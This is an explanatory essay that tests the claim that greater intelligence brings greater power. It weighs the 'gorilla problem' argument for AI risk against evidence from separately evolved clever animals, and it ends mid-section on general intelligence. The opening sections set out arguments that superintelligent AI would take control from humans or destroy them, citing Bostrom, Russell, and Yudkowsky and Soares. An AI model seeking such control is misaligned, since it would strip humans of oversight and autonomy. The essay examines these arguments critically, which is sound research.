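# Does intelligence bring power? Evidence from the separate evolution of clever animals, and what it means for AI

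## Why do people think that greater intelligence brings greater power?

Biologists ask whether clever animals survive, spread or control their surroundings better than less clever ones. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) more often take it for granted that intelligence brings power. They reason that humans are the cleverest animals and dominate all the others, so machines cleverer than humans would probably dominate humans. Crows and parrots, whales and dolphins, and octopuses and their relatives also learn fast and solve new problems, and they evolved these abilities largely independently of apes and of each other. Their success or failure is therefore further evidence about a claim that usually rests on humans alone.

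### The argument from human dominance

Stripped down, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans are more intelligent than other animals.
2. That is why humans control the fate of other animals, chimpanzees and gorillas included.
3. People will build AI systems that are more intelligent than humans.
4. Those systems would therefore stand to humans as humans stand to chimpanzees.

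The conclusion also depends on the usually unstated assumption that intelligence would do for other agents what it did for one species of primate. Someone could accept all the claims about humans and chimpanzees and still doubt this assumption.

The best-known version of this argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which starts from the last common ancestor of humans and the great apes. "Relatively minor changes in brain size and neurological organization" then led to a great leap in cognitive ability, which brought abstract thought, complex communication and a far better way of accumulating information over the generations. Technology followed, then farming, denser populations and more ideas. According to Bostrom, human productive capacity in early prehistory took about a million years to grow enough to sustain another million people at subsistence level.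 By 5000 BC this took two centuries, and today it takes ninety minutes. If minor changes to an ape brain had such large effects, further improvements might have much larger ones. In the book's abstract, Bostrom extends the argument to machines. Just as the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, the fate of humankind would depend on what a machine superintelligence did. *Superintelligence 8*, a post on one of the book's chapters, mentions a review in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised the claim that a slightly expanded set of mental abilities explains human dominance.

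Stuart Russell, also a computer scientist, gave the worry its usual name, the gorilla problem, in his book *Human Compatible* (2019; passage reprinted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*). Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans. Russell writes of the gorillas: "Their species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow." The gorilla problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes machines substantially more intelligent than they are. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues from nearly the same premises as those listed here, and traces the reasoning to a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing expected machines to take control at some stage. Russell thinks the problem may have a solution. He and Bostrom both point out that humans have an advantage over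 the gorillas' ancestors, because humans can design the thing that might surpass them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that humans would by default lose control of superhuman AI and probably not survive. Their first chapter, *Humanity's Special Power*, identifies that power as intelligence. In the book's online supplement, under *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, they compare humans with the peregrine falcon, which dives at 240 miles per hour, and the sperm whale, which dives miles below the surface. Humans have flown faster and gone deeper in machines they designed, although natural selection never prepared their ancestors for either. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in *The Power of Intelligence*, a 2007 essay on MIRI's website. In his account, predators and prey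 competed for ages, some evolving shells and others evolving ways to crack them, but no species won because each was confined to its own niche (the conditions and ways of living in which it can maintain itself). Then came humans, soft creatures without armour, claws or venom, who eventually manipulated DNA and walked on the Moon. Bostrom attributes much of humans' power to accumulated knowledge, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise the versatility of the individual mind.

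### What intelligence and power mean

Intelligence, in both animals and machines, can be defined as the ability to learn, predict and solve new problems across many kinds of situation. Bostrom defines it similarly, as common sense plus an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of natural and abstract domains. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Prediction is anticipating what one will observe, and one can score it objectively because there is only one reality to check it against. Steering is finding the actions that lead to a chosen outcome. Two people can be equally good at steering and pursue different outcomes, as generals on opposite sides of a war may do.

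Russell defines a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, and power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. Together, these definitions come close to making "intelligence brings power" true by wording alone. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and hearing in reply that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world. Patel concedes that, by this standard, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes the same complaint about prediction and steering, noting that an economist can understand markets without directing them and that Google Maps can predict a commute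 but cannot clear the traffic.

The complaint is only partly right. Russell's definition concerns how well an agent chooses among the means it has, and a brilliant prisoner may choose perfectly and still achieve little. The problem arises when people infer intelligence from results, such as by citing human dominance as proof of what minds can do. Learning and problem-solving are safer measures of intelligence, because an experimenter can test them in a caged animal that controls nothing, so whether they bring power remains a question of fact.

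Patel thinks intelligence and power are only weakly linked among people, because physicists don't run the world and powerful people have the authority and trust to get many others to work with them. A commenter on the post replied that this shows only that other traits, such as charisma and appetite for risk, matter too, and asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Patel is also comparing humans with each other, and they differ much less in intelligence from one another than from gorillas.

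A further difficulty is that "more intelligent" suggests a single scale. Russell rejects such a scale for AI because a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember. Yudkowsky and Soares answer, in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, that if one sister is better at one thing and the other is better at two thousand, it is silly to call them equal. For their purposes, AI only has to surpass humans at skills of great practical importance. Their answer is also reasonable for humans and chimpanzees, but it helps less in comparing a crow with an octopus, since each may be better than the other at many things.

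Power is the ability to change one's surroundings to suit one's ends. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales separates two notions of power. "Power over" is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, while "power to" is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains power to do many things and takes nothing from anyone; the patients gain as well. Domination, Bales's term for illegitimate power over someone, always has a loser. So even if AI systems gain "power to", it does not follow that humans will lose. Arguing that they will, because one party's power is another's loss, confuses "power to" with "power over".

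Bales thinks that "power to" can lead to losses for others in two ways. An agent may gather scarce resources, or it may use its abilities to remake a world that others have to live in. Gorillas suffer in both ways. They lose their forest when people clear it for farmland, even though those people aren't trying to make the gorillas do anything. For animals, it also helps to define "power over" more loosely than Bales does, as the ability to prevail over other agents, whether by driving them off food or by killing them.

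The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* lists two separate premises in Yudkowsky and Soares's book: that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, and that it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect. Evidence from animals bears only on the first. On the second, Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, doubt that selection would make AI systems selfish so long as people choose which ones to keep, as breeders do with domestic animals. We can more or less assume that wild animals want food, safety and mates, because natural selection favours animals that get them.

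### One pair of species

The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* raises the most direct objection to the argument. Its author, who calls the post "underinformed musings", grants that humans are smarter than chimpanzees and utterly dominant over them, but points out that this is only one example. Chimpanzees themselves share their range with leopards, and in places with lions. As far as the author can tell, they do not dominate these less intelligent animals or reshape their environment much, and the big cats kill them fairly often (field studies can check this). The author knows of no general pattern in which smarter animals are safe from less smart ones, wipe out those that threaten them, or control the local ecosystem.

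Comparing humans with chimpanzees cannot show that intelligence in particular explains human success, though it may have contributed. Humans also differ from chimpanzees in having language, more dexterous hands, much larger cooperating groups and knowledge that builds up over generations, and any of these, or some mixture, might be the explanation. In a newspaper column, *Chimps can do something that AI can’t*, Flam suggests that people readily settle on intelligence because humans are hierarchical primates who equate high rank with dominance, so once they rank minds by intelligence, they expect the top one to rule. That may explain why people believe that greater intelligence brings greater power, but it has no bearing on whether they are right.

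The timing of humans' rise to power also makes it hard to tell how much intelligence contributed. One commenter on the forum post quotes the writer David Chapman, who argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that their most empowering technologies began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, with no matching rise in innate intelligence. If so, humans went from very little power to enormous power with much the same brain. Another commenter thinks this account underrates hunter-gatherers, who already depended on cooking, grinding and other skills that they had to learn from each other. Even on that view, though, a good deal of human power came from learning from others, which no individual brain could supply.

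A third objection is that the cleverer party doesn't necessarily win fights. In the Hawk-Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973, two animals contest a resource, and each may escalate or back down. If fighting is harmful enough, aggressive and peaceful strategies can coexist indefinitely, which helps to explain why a stag will often yield to a rival without a fight. The same game describes two drivers speeding towards each other. A driver who visibly commits to going straight beats a rational opponent, whose best response is to swerve, and making that commitment takes no great intelligence. So a cleverer animal may do no better in a contest where both sides want to avoid a fight. This objection applies mainly to power over others, and intelligence may still help an animal to find new food or build a shelter.

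### Why separate lineages count as separate tests

We can get a sample larger than one by looking at convergent evolution, in which a similar trait evolves separately in lineages whose common ancestor lacked it. A lineage is a line of descent, such as the crow family or the whales. Birds and bats both fly, but their last common ancestor did not, so flight evolved at least twice.

Species that inherited a trait from the same ancestor are not independent evidence about that trait. The crow family has more than a hundred species, but if their common ancestor was already clever, they count as one case. Chimpanzees likewise add little independent evidence to the human case, because both species inherited much of their intelligence from a common ancestor that lived only about six or seven million years ago. By contrast, the last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years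 ago. The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small, wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system.

These lineages are useful because they differ in so much besides intelligence. Crows have beaks and wings, dolphins have flippers and can't light fires, and octopuses have eight arms and usually live short lives. If clever animals tended to gain power despite such differences, we could attribute that power to intelligence. If only humans did, we would have to look for whatever humans have and the others lack. There are perhaps only four or five such lineages, so biologists also compare hundreds of species within the larger groups. For those comparisons, they mostly have to use relative brain size as a rough stand-in for intelligence. This is an animal's brain size compared with what would be expected for its body size.

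### Three hypotheses and four measures of success

One hypothesis is that intelligence is useful almost everywhere. Yudkowsky and Soares's examples of the falcon and the whale suggest this, and so does an example in *General intelligence*, a page on the forum LessWrong. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, while a human can look at both and imagine a gigantic dam reinforced with honeycomb. If the hypothesis is right, clever lineages should tend to do better than their less clever relatives in most habitats and with most kinds of body, and the cleverer they are, the better they should do.

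The rival hypothesis is that intelligence is a specialisation, like echolocation in bats, that is useful in some ways of life and a waste of energy in others. The primatologist Frans de Waal encourages this view of animal minds. Scientific American's *Making the Case That Animals Are Impressively Smart* quotes his complaint that it is unfair to ask whether a squirrel can count to ten if counting is not what a squirrel's life is about. However, de Waal was writing about how to test animals, and a mind suited to one way of life might still be useful in another. If intelligence is a specialisation, large-brained animals should cluster in particular niches and do no better overall than other animals.

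Intelligence may bring great power only above some threshold. The forum post leans towards this view and proposes a qualitative divide between humans and all other animals. Commenters suggest several things that might mark the divide, such as weapons better than any natural ones, shelter and stored food, but most of them favour the ability to accumulate knowledge. What a threshold would mean for AI depends on whether there is another one higher up, which the forum post calls an open question. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, thinks there isn't, because the gap in understanding and technology between chimpanzees and modern humans is in an important sense a step from zero to one, which can be taken only once.

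A threshold is compatible with specialisation, since intelligence might be one more specialised trait below the threshold and useful nearly everywhere above it. The hypothesis is hard to test because only one living species is above the threshold, so almost any finding in which humans are the exception will fit it. It only restates that humans are exceptional unless there is independent evidence of what the threshold consists of and why other clever animals have not crossed it.

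All of these hypotheses are about how well clever animals do, and there are at least four ways of doing well:

- individual survival: whether an animal lives longer or dies less often than others in the same conditions;
- persistence of the lineage: whether it avoids extinction over long periods;
- spread: whether it moves into new regions and habitats and maintains itself there;
- control over surroundings and rivals: whether it changes its environment to suit itself and prevails over other animals.

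Long life, survival as a species, geographic spread and control over the environment are different kinds of success, and an animal can do well on one and badly on the rest. Giant tortoises in the Galápagos can live for more than a century, yet several kinds are extinct. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for more than 400 million years but have almost no control over their environment. Brown rats have reached every continent except Antarctica, largely as stowaways on human ships. Beavers flood valleys, mostly by instinct. The argument about AI concerns control, but biologists can measure survival and spread much more easily. Evidence that large-brained birds die less often doesn't show that they have more control over their environment.

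## How similar are the mental abilities of apes, crows, dolphins and octopuses?

Crows and parrots match great apes on many of the tests that researchers have given to both. Dolphins rival apes in some respects and probably surpass them at imitation. Cuttlefish, close relatives of octopuses, have passed a few tests that psychologists designed for birds and primates. The comparison is patchy because researchers have given hardly any test to all of these groups, and many of the best-known results come from a few animals.

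### How distantly the groups are related

The last common ancestor of birds and mammals was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) dates the split to 324 million years ago, while *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* (Miller, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) dates it to roughly 296 million. Vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) split far earlier, more than 550 million years ago. Whales and dolphins are much more closely related to apes than birds or octopuses are. According to *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* (Marino, Connor and colleagues, 2007), their last common ancestor with primates lived over 95 million years ago, and whales evolved from hoofed land mammals about 55 million years ago.

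Dolphins, birds and octopuses evolved their intelligence independently of apes to different degrees. Dolphins inherited the same basic mammalian brain as apes, but their brains grew larger separately. Octopuses share little with apes except neurons and some of the genes that build them. Crows and parrots fall in between, and biologists have argued for decades about how much of the brain circuitry involved birds and mammals inherited from their common ancestor.

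### Did birds and mammals inherit the same circuits?

The argument is about the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which all vertebrates have. In mammals, most of it becomes the neocortex, a six-layered outer sheet of neurons that handles perception, reasoning and, in humans, language. Birds have no such sheet. Most of their pallium consists of clusters of neurons, and its largest part is the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR). A century ago, anatomists took these clusters as a sign that birds acted mainly by reflex.

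Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* describes how research overturned that view. In the 1960s Harvey Karten traced the connections in pigeon brains and found that the DVR was wired much like the neocortex. He concluded in 1969 that birds and mammals had inherited the same circuits. A few decades later Luis Puelles compared embryos and found that the neocortex and the DVR grow from different regions of the pallium, which suggested that they had evolved separately. For years one camp went on studying adult circuits while the other studied embryos.

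In February 2025, *Science* published three studies that bear on the dispute. One of them, *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025), compared chicks, mice and geckos. In all three animals, sensory information passes through a circuit with three stations. One set of neurons receives it from the thalamus (a relay station deeper in the brain), another combines it, and a third sends the result out of the pallium. To find out when each station forms, the researchers injected chick embryos at three stages with a chemical that marks newly formed cells, then checked where the marked neurons had settled.

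In the chick's dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), the neurons that receive incoming signals form first. In the mouse, other neurons form before the receiving ones, and neurons that combine information form last. The chick's hyperpallium, a smaller structure above the DVR, develops on a different timetable from both. Geckos have one circuit that develops in the mouse's order and another that develops like the chick's DVR.

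The team also recorded which genes were active in individual cells. Inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other neurons, were very similar in chicks and mice. Excitatory neurons, which pass signals on and make up the three stations, had mostly diverged. The only clear resemblance the team found among early-forming excitatory neurons was between a group in the chick's DVR and some deep neurons at the side of the mouse's cortex.

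*Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2024), an early version of another of the *Science* papers, measured gene activity across the whole chicken pallium. It covered 91,829 cells from adult birds and 142,429 from embryos, and compared the adult cells with those of mice, lizards and turtles. Nearly all of the chicken's types of inhibitory neuron had a clear counterpart in the mouse, as did several excitatory types in the hippocampus, which is important for memory and navigation. Most other excitatory neurons had changed a great deal.

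They also found that neurons in the chicken's hyperpallium and nidopallium, the largest part of the DVR, start out in different regions of the embryo and remain mostly distinct until shortly before hatching. In the adult, many of them are almost impossible to tell apart. If similar cells can come from different starting points in a single bird, similar circuits in a bird and a mammal are weak evidence of a common origin.

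In the third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and their colleagues used deep learning to compare different species' enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control which genes a cell uses. The enhancer patterns in inhibitory neurons and non-neuronal cells were very similar in birds and mammals. According to Quanta Magazine, mice, chickens and humans also share some of the DNA that influences how the neocortex or the DVR develops.

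Birds and mammals thus inherited a pallium, similar stem cells that build it, most types of inhibitory neuron, parts of the hippocampus and some of the genetic controls. They seem to have separately evolved most of their excitatory neurons and the sensory circuits these neurons form.

That conclusion depends partly on what counts as inherited. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues assume that an inherited circuit must develop in the same region and in the same order in both animals. Some other biologists treat cells as inherited if they use the same genes, even if they come from different parts of the embryo. Biologists also disagree about how the regions of the embryonic pallium correspond across vertebrates, a debate that *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* calls long-standing. When Quanta Magazine asked who had been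 right, the neurobiologist Maria Tosches said Puelles, Onur Güntürkün leaned towards Karten, and Fernando García-Moreno, who led the chick, mouse and gecko study, said both were right.

The magazine's headline also claims more than the experiments show. They studied chickens, mice and geckos, which are not known for high intelligence, and circuits that process information from the senses. The family tree is a better reason to think that high intelligence evolved separately in crows and apes. Most descendants of their common ancestor, including lizards, turtles and most birds and mammals, lack it, so the ancestor probably lacked it too. The cell studies show that crows and apes had fewer inherited brain components in common than Karten supposed, which makes them better evidence that evolution can arrive at intelligence by more than one route.

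### Ravens and crows

In 2020, Simone Pika and colleagues published the most direct comparison of birds with apes. They gave eight hand-raised ravens the Primate Cognition Test Battery, a set of tasks designed for apes and children, such as tracking food under moving cups, judging which of two amounts is larger, and using a human's gesture to find a reward. They tested the ravens at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months old and compared the birds' scores with those of 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Even at four months, the ravens did about as well as the apes on most tasks, though they did worse on the spatial ones.

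Eight ravens is a small sample, and being raised by hand may have helped the birds, since ravens that grow up among people get a lot of practice with human gestures. But the apes in the comparison also lived among people, and familiarity with humans wouldn't explain why the ravens could compare quantities.

In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath tested planning in five ravens. The birds learned that a particular tool opened a box with food in it. Later, with the box gone, they usually chose that tool from a tray of objects, even when the box would not return until the next day. They did much the same with a token they could exchange for food. As Güntürkün and colleagues note, the ravens would also turn down a small immediate reward to get a larger one later.

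Critics have suggested that the ravens may simply have come to value the tool and the token because both had led to food in training, without imagining using them later. Johan Lind later showed that a computer model of associative learning, with no ability to plan, could reproduce the ravens' choices. The experiment is therefore good evidence of patience and lasting learning, but weaker evidence of foresight.

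In 2002 researchers in Oxford reported that Betty, a New Caledonian crow, had bent a straight piece of wire into a hook to lift a small bucket of food. This looked like sudden insight, but years later other researchers found that wild-caught crows of the same species often bend their stick tools, so Betty may have been adapting a natural habit. Later tests described by Güntürkün and colleagues are harder to dismiss. In these, New Caledonian crows had to use tools in sequence while some of the tools and the apparatus were out of sight, so they had to remember what was where and plan around it.

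Working memory (the ability to hold information in mind for a short time and use it) is easier to measure. People with more of it tend to score higher on reasoning tests. Balakhonov and Rose (2017, *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity*) trained two hand-raised carrion crows for about ten months on a task that other researchers had used with monkeys. A crow saw between two and five coloured squares on a screen. The squares vanished, then reappeared with one colour changed, and the crow had to peck the changed square. Both birds were right about 95% of the time with two squares and 82% with three. With four squares, one bird scored 74% and the other 78%. With five, their scores fell to 56% and 57%.

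Balakhonov and Rose conclude that crows can hold about four items in mind, much like monkeys, but they acknowledge that such figures depend heavily on the method. Earlier studies put the capacity of rhesus monkeys at either two or four items, and that of pigeons at one or two. The monkeys clearly outperformed the pigeons when both took the same test, but we can't safely compare figures from different laboratories.

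Most of this work concerns what adult birds can do. *Development of cognition in corvids* (Miller, Claisse and colleagues, 2026) reviews 47 studies of how mental abilities develop in the crow family (corvids). The best-studied ability is object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. In the test for its highest stage, an animal watches an experimenter put food under a cup and move the cup behind a screen, where the experimenter secretly takes the food out. When the animal finds the cup empty, it should look behind the screen. Great apes, parrots and several corvids can do this. But the corvid studies that the review compares had only 5 to 19 birds each, and researchers in Austria collected the data for 21 of the 47 studies. Much of what biologists believe about young corvids therefore comes from a few dozen birds in a few aviaries.

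Larger reviews have compared corvids, parrots and primates across many kinds of task, 28 kinds in one case, and found them about equal. Güntürkün and colleagues rely on these reviews when they describe corvids and parrots as the cognitive equals of great apes. But the reviews tend to combine the achievements of different species. The best evidence of memory for particular events comes from jays, New Caledonian crows make the best tools, and ravens have done best at planning. No single bird has shown all of these abilities, and Balakhonov and Rose acknowledge that some could be special adaptations. Whether the abilities reflect one general intelligence is a separate question.

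### Chimpanzees

Apes set the standard in these comparisons, and they have shown some abilities that crows have yet to match. In 2025 Hanna Schleihauf, Jan Engelmann and colleagues published experiments on whether chimpanzees change their minds for good reasons. Chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda had to work out which of two boxes contained food. They got a clue pointing to one box and made a choice. Then they got a clue pointing to the other box and could choose again. Some clues were strong, such as a glimpse of the food, and others were weak, such as a rattle when the experimenter shook the box.

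The chimpanzees usually switched when the new clue was stronger than the old one and stuck with their choice when it was weaker, so they could not have been following whichever clue came last. Another of the experiments suggests that they were not just preferring sight to sound either. When the experimenters undermined a clue they had already given, for instance by showing that a stone had made the noise, the chimpanzees gave that clue less weight. This is one of the clearest signs that any animal keeps track of why it believes something. Ravens and parrots could take much the same test, since it only requires a choice between boxes.

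Some results on apes have been overstated too. In 2007 researchers in Kyoto reported that Ayumu, a young chimpanzee, was better than university students at remembering the positions of five numerals after seeing them for about a fifth of a second. Many people took this to mean that chimpanzees have better short-term memories than humans, but Ayumu had practised for far longer than the students. When other researchers gave people comparable practice, they did as well as Ayumu.

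### Dolphins and whales

Bottlenose dolphins are the best known non-human imitators, in the sense that no other animal is known to imitate as well. Marino and colleagues describe an experiment in which two dolphins floated side by side, separated by a partition that let them see each other but not each other's trainer. One trainer signalled a behaviour to the first dolphin or told it to choose one. The other trainer then told the second dolphin either to copy what it had seen or to do something else. The dolphins copied both familiar and new behaviours. They also imitated people, and one used its tail in place of a human leg. Chimpanzees find it difficult to imitate in this way.

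Dolphins also copy sounds. When researchers played them computer-generated noises underwater, the dolphins reproduced a variety of patterns accurately, sometimes exactly an octave higher or lower. In the wild, this ability seems to give them something like names. Each bottlenose dolphin develops its own signature whistle when young. In 2013 Stephanie King and Vincent Janik played artificial copies of these whistles to wild dolphins off Scotland, and the animals tended to answer copies of their own whistle but not those of others. This is good evidence that the whistles are learned labels for individuals, but it doesn't show that dolphins have words for other things or a grammar to combine them, although humans have taught captive dolphins to follow word order in artificial languages.

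Some groups of whales and dolphins also hunt in ways that others of their species do not. Some dolphins carry sponges on their snouts to probe for prey, and appear to learn this from one another. Killer whale mothers may teach their calves to catch seals on beaches. The best-documented case is in humpback whales off New England. In 1980, observers saw one slap the water with its tail before blowing bubbles around a shoal of fish, and by 2007 more than a third of the population did so. Jenny Allen and colleagues used decades of records to show that whales were more likely to take up the technique if they spent time with others that already used it. This points to social learning, though the records can't show how the first whale came up with the technique or how much understanding that took.

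The neuroscientist Paul Manger doubted that whales' large brains have much to do with intelligence. He argued that they are large because they contain many glial cells (the brain's supporting cells), which produced heat as the oceans cooled over 30 million years ago. He also saw no good evidence of complex thinking in whales or dolphins. Marino and colleagues reply that toothed whales became smaller at that time, whereas animals coping with cold generally become larger. They add that the ratio of glial cells to neurons normally rises as mammalian brains get bigger.

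Their reply is convincing about heat, but its evidence of intelligence comes very largely from one species. Almost all the laboratory work used bottlenose dolphins, often only one or two trained animals. Two bottlenose dolphins, for instance, passed the mirror test for self-recognition. Sperm whales have the largest brains of any animal, at around nine kilograms, but nobody has been able to give one a memory test or a puzzle box. Biologists have evidence of culture and communication in the great whales but almost none of problem-solving, so they can't really say whether these whales are cleverer than chimpanzees.

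### Cuttlefish and octopuses

Many stories are told about octopuses unscrewing jars or escaping from their tanks, but there are better experiments on cuttlefish. In 2021 Alexandra Schnell and colleagues gave six cuttlefish a version of the marshmallow test, in which children can have one treat now or two if they wait. The cuttlefish could eat a piece of raw prawn immediately or wait for a live shrimp, which they preferred. All six waited, and the longest each would wait ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. They didn't wait when they could see the shrimp but could never get it. The cuttlefish that waited longest also learned fastest in a separate task.

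These delays are similar to some that crows, parrots and monkeys have managed, but it would be a mistake to rank the species by them, because the versions of the task that Miller and colleagues list make different demands. In some, the animal chooses once and then only has to wait. In others, it has to hold food in its beak or hand without eating it, and can give in at any moment. Their review also found very few studies that compare birds and primates directly. Cuttlefish may also be especially good at waiting because they spend much of their time camouflaged and motionless, and break camouflage when they feed.

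Schnell and colleagues also tested whether cuttlefish remember what they ate, where and how long ago. They used 24 animals, half about a year old and half close to two, which is old for a cuttlefish. The animals learned that prawn was available after either a short or a long delay, but that their favourite shrimp came back only after three hours. The locations changed daily, so to choose well, a cuttlefish had to recall where each food had been that day and how much time had passed. The old animals did as well as the young ones, although in humans this kind of memory tends to fade with age.

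The design resembles an earlier experiment with scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it. Jays that had hidden both peanuts and wax worms looked for the worms, their favourite, after a few hours. After five days they looked for the peanuts instead, because they had learned that the worms would be rotten by then. Psychologists call this ability "episodic-like" memory because human episodic memory, as *Time in mind* (Pendleton and Clayton, 2026) defines it, includes a sense of reliving the event. A jay or a cuttlefish can show that it knows what happened, where and when, but no one has found a way to test whether it relives the event.

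The evidence for octopuses themselves is thinner. A 1992 study reported that octopuses could learn which of two balls to attack by watching another octopus, which was surprising because octopuses mostly live alone. Other scientists soon questioned the study's methods, and the claim remains in doubt. Biologists know only about 60 of the roughly 800 living cephalopod species in detail, according to *The Current State of Cephalopod Science* (O'Brien, Roumbedakis and Winkelmann, 2018).

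O'Brien and colleagues explain that the first octopus genome revealed a greatly expanded family of genes for protocadherins, proteins that are important in the development of neurons. Biologists had previously known of such an expansion only in vertebrates, so octopuses and vertebrates seem to have expanded the same ancient family of genes separately. Their nervous systems differ greatly in other ways. A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms.

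### How a 10-gram brain can rival a 400-gram one

Corvids and parrots that are as clever as chimpanzees have brains of 5 to 20 grams, while a chimpanzee's brain weighs about 400 grams. This is possible partly because bird neurons are small and tightly packed. Güntürkün and colleagues report that bird brains contain twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same volume, and up to four times as many as rodent brains. Birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium, where flexible behaviour mostly originates. The share is 62% in parrots and 78% in songbirds, the group that includes crows, compared with 19% in primates. A rook's brain weighs the same as a marmoset's but has three times as many neurons in the pallium.

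Dense packing narrows the gap without closing it:

| Animal | Neurons in the pallium |
| --- | --- |
| Raven | 1.2 billion |
| Kea (a New Zealand parrot) | 1.28 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 7.4 billion |

If ravens are as clever as chimpanzees, they manage it with about a sixth as many of these neurons. Güntürkün and colleagues suggest that cleverness depends on the number of associative neurons, which lie between the areas for sensation and those for movement. Crows have about twice as many of them as ostriches, although ostriches have much larger brains. Crows also have roughly as many associative neurons as chimpanzees have neurons of any kind in the prefrontal cortex, the area at the front of the brain most involved in planning and decisions. Güntürkün and colleagues note that this comparison is not quite fair, because chimpanzees have associative neurons elsewhere too. Energy use is less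 of a problem than one might expect, since pigeon neurons use about a third as much energy as mammalian ones.

The same authors propose four features that clever birds and clever mammals evolved separately, and that may be hard to do without:

- a large number of associative neurons in the pallium;
- an area that does the work of the prefrontal cortex;
- a dense supply of dopamine to the associative areas, which signals when an action has succeeded;
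- a form of working memory that relies on short, changing bursts of activity rather than a steady signal.

Birds' counterpart to the prefrontal cortex is at the back of the brain. Its neurons respond to abstract rules and numbers, and stay active while a crow is remembering something. It lies in the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR) and has no layers, so the six-layered neocortex can't be essential for complex thought, though it may be useful for processing sensory information.

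Güntürkün and colleagues call their list speculative, and some of their own evidence supports that caution. Pigeons also have the prefrontal-like area, and even crocodiles have a tiny version of it with plenty of dopamine. Yet pigeons learn much more slowly than crows and find it harder to apply a rule to new examples. The area and its dopamine supply may be necessary for complex thought, but they evidently aren't enough. Crows and pigeons do differ in their number of associative neurons, which makes that the most promising item on the list.

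Comparing birds and primates with similar numbers of neurons can help test whether neuron count matters more than layout. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* (2019) compared macaws and squirrel monkeys, which have just over 3 billion neurons in the whole brain, with grey parrots and owl monkeys, which have about half as many. Too few laboratory tests were comparable, so the researchers described how each animal behaves in the wild, removed clues to its identity where they could, and asked 83 people to judge the descriptions. The raters thought the two animals with more neurons were more intelligent, mainly because of their tool use, and did not favour either birds or primates. That fits the idea that different layouts can work equally well, but a survey of people's impressions is weaker evidence than tests of the animals themselves.

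Octopuses would be a tougher test of the list, because they have no pallium. If they turned out to have their own equivalents of a prefrontal area and a dopamine signal, there might be only a few ways to build a clever brain. Güntürkün and colleagues leave open whether their proposal holds outside vertebrates.

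## Is animal intelligence one general ability or a set of separate skills?

A bird that survives the winter on seeds it has buried needs an excellent memory for places but may be no better than other birds at anything else. The abilities of crows, dolphins and octopuses may all be like this, each suited to one part of the animal's way of life. If so, the success or failure of these animals is good evidence about specific skills, such as place memory or tool use, but poor evidence about intelligence in general.

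Psychologists call such specialised skills modules. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, explain why biologists might expect animal minds to contain little besides modules. When a species faces the same problem for many generations, natural selection can produce a quick, reliable solution that needs little brain tissue. General learning is slower, doesn't always lead to useful behaviour and needs more brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy, so general learning should evolve mainly where conditions are hard to predict. Burkart and colleagues therefore start by assuming that a mind consists only of modules, unless evidence of general intelligence shows otherwise.

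### How to extract a general factor

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of this tendency. Suppose five crows take three tests, each marked out of ten. The first tests memory, the second requires the bird to go around a barrier to reach food, and the third requires it to switch objects when the reward moves.

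| Crow | Memory | Detour | Switching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Crows 4 and 5 are the best overall, although crow 2 beats crow 4 at switching. A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests rise together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such relationship. Here every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5.

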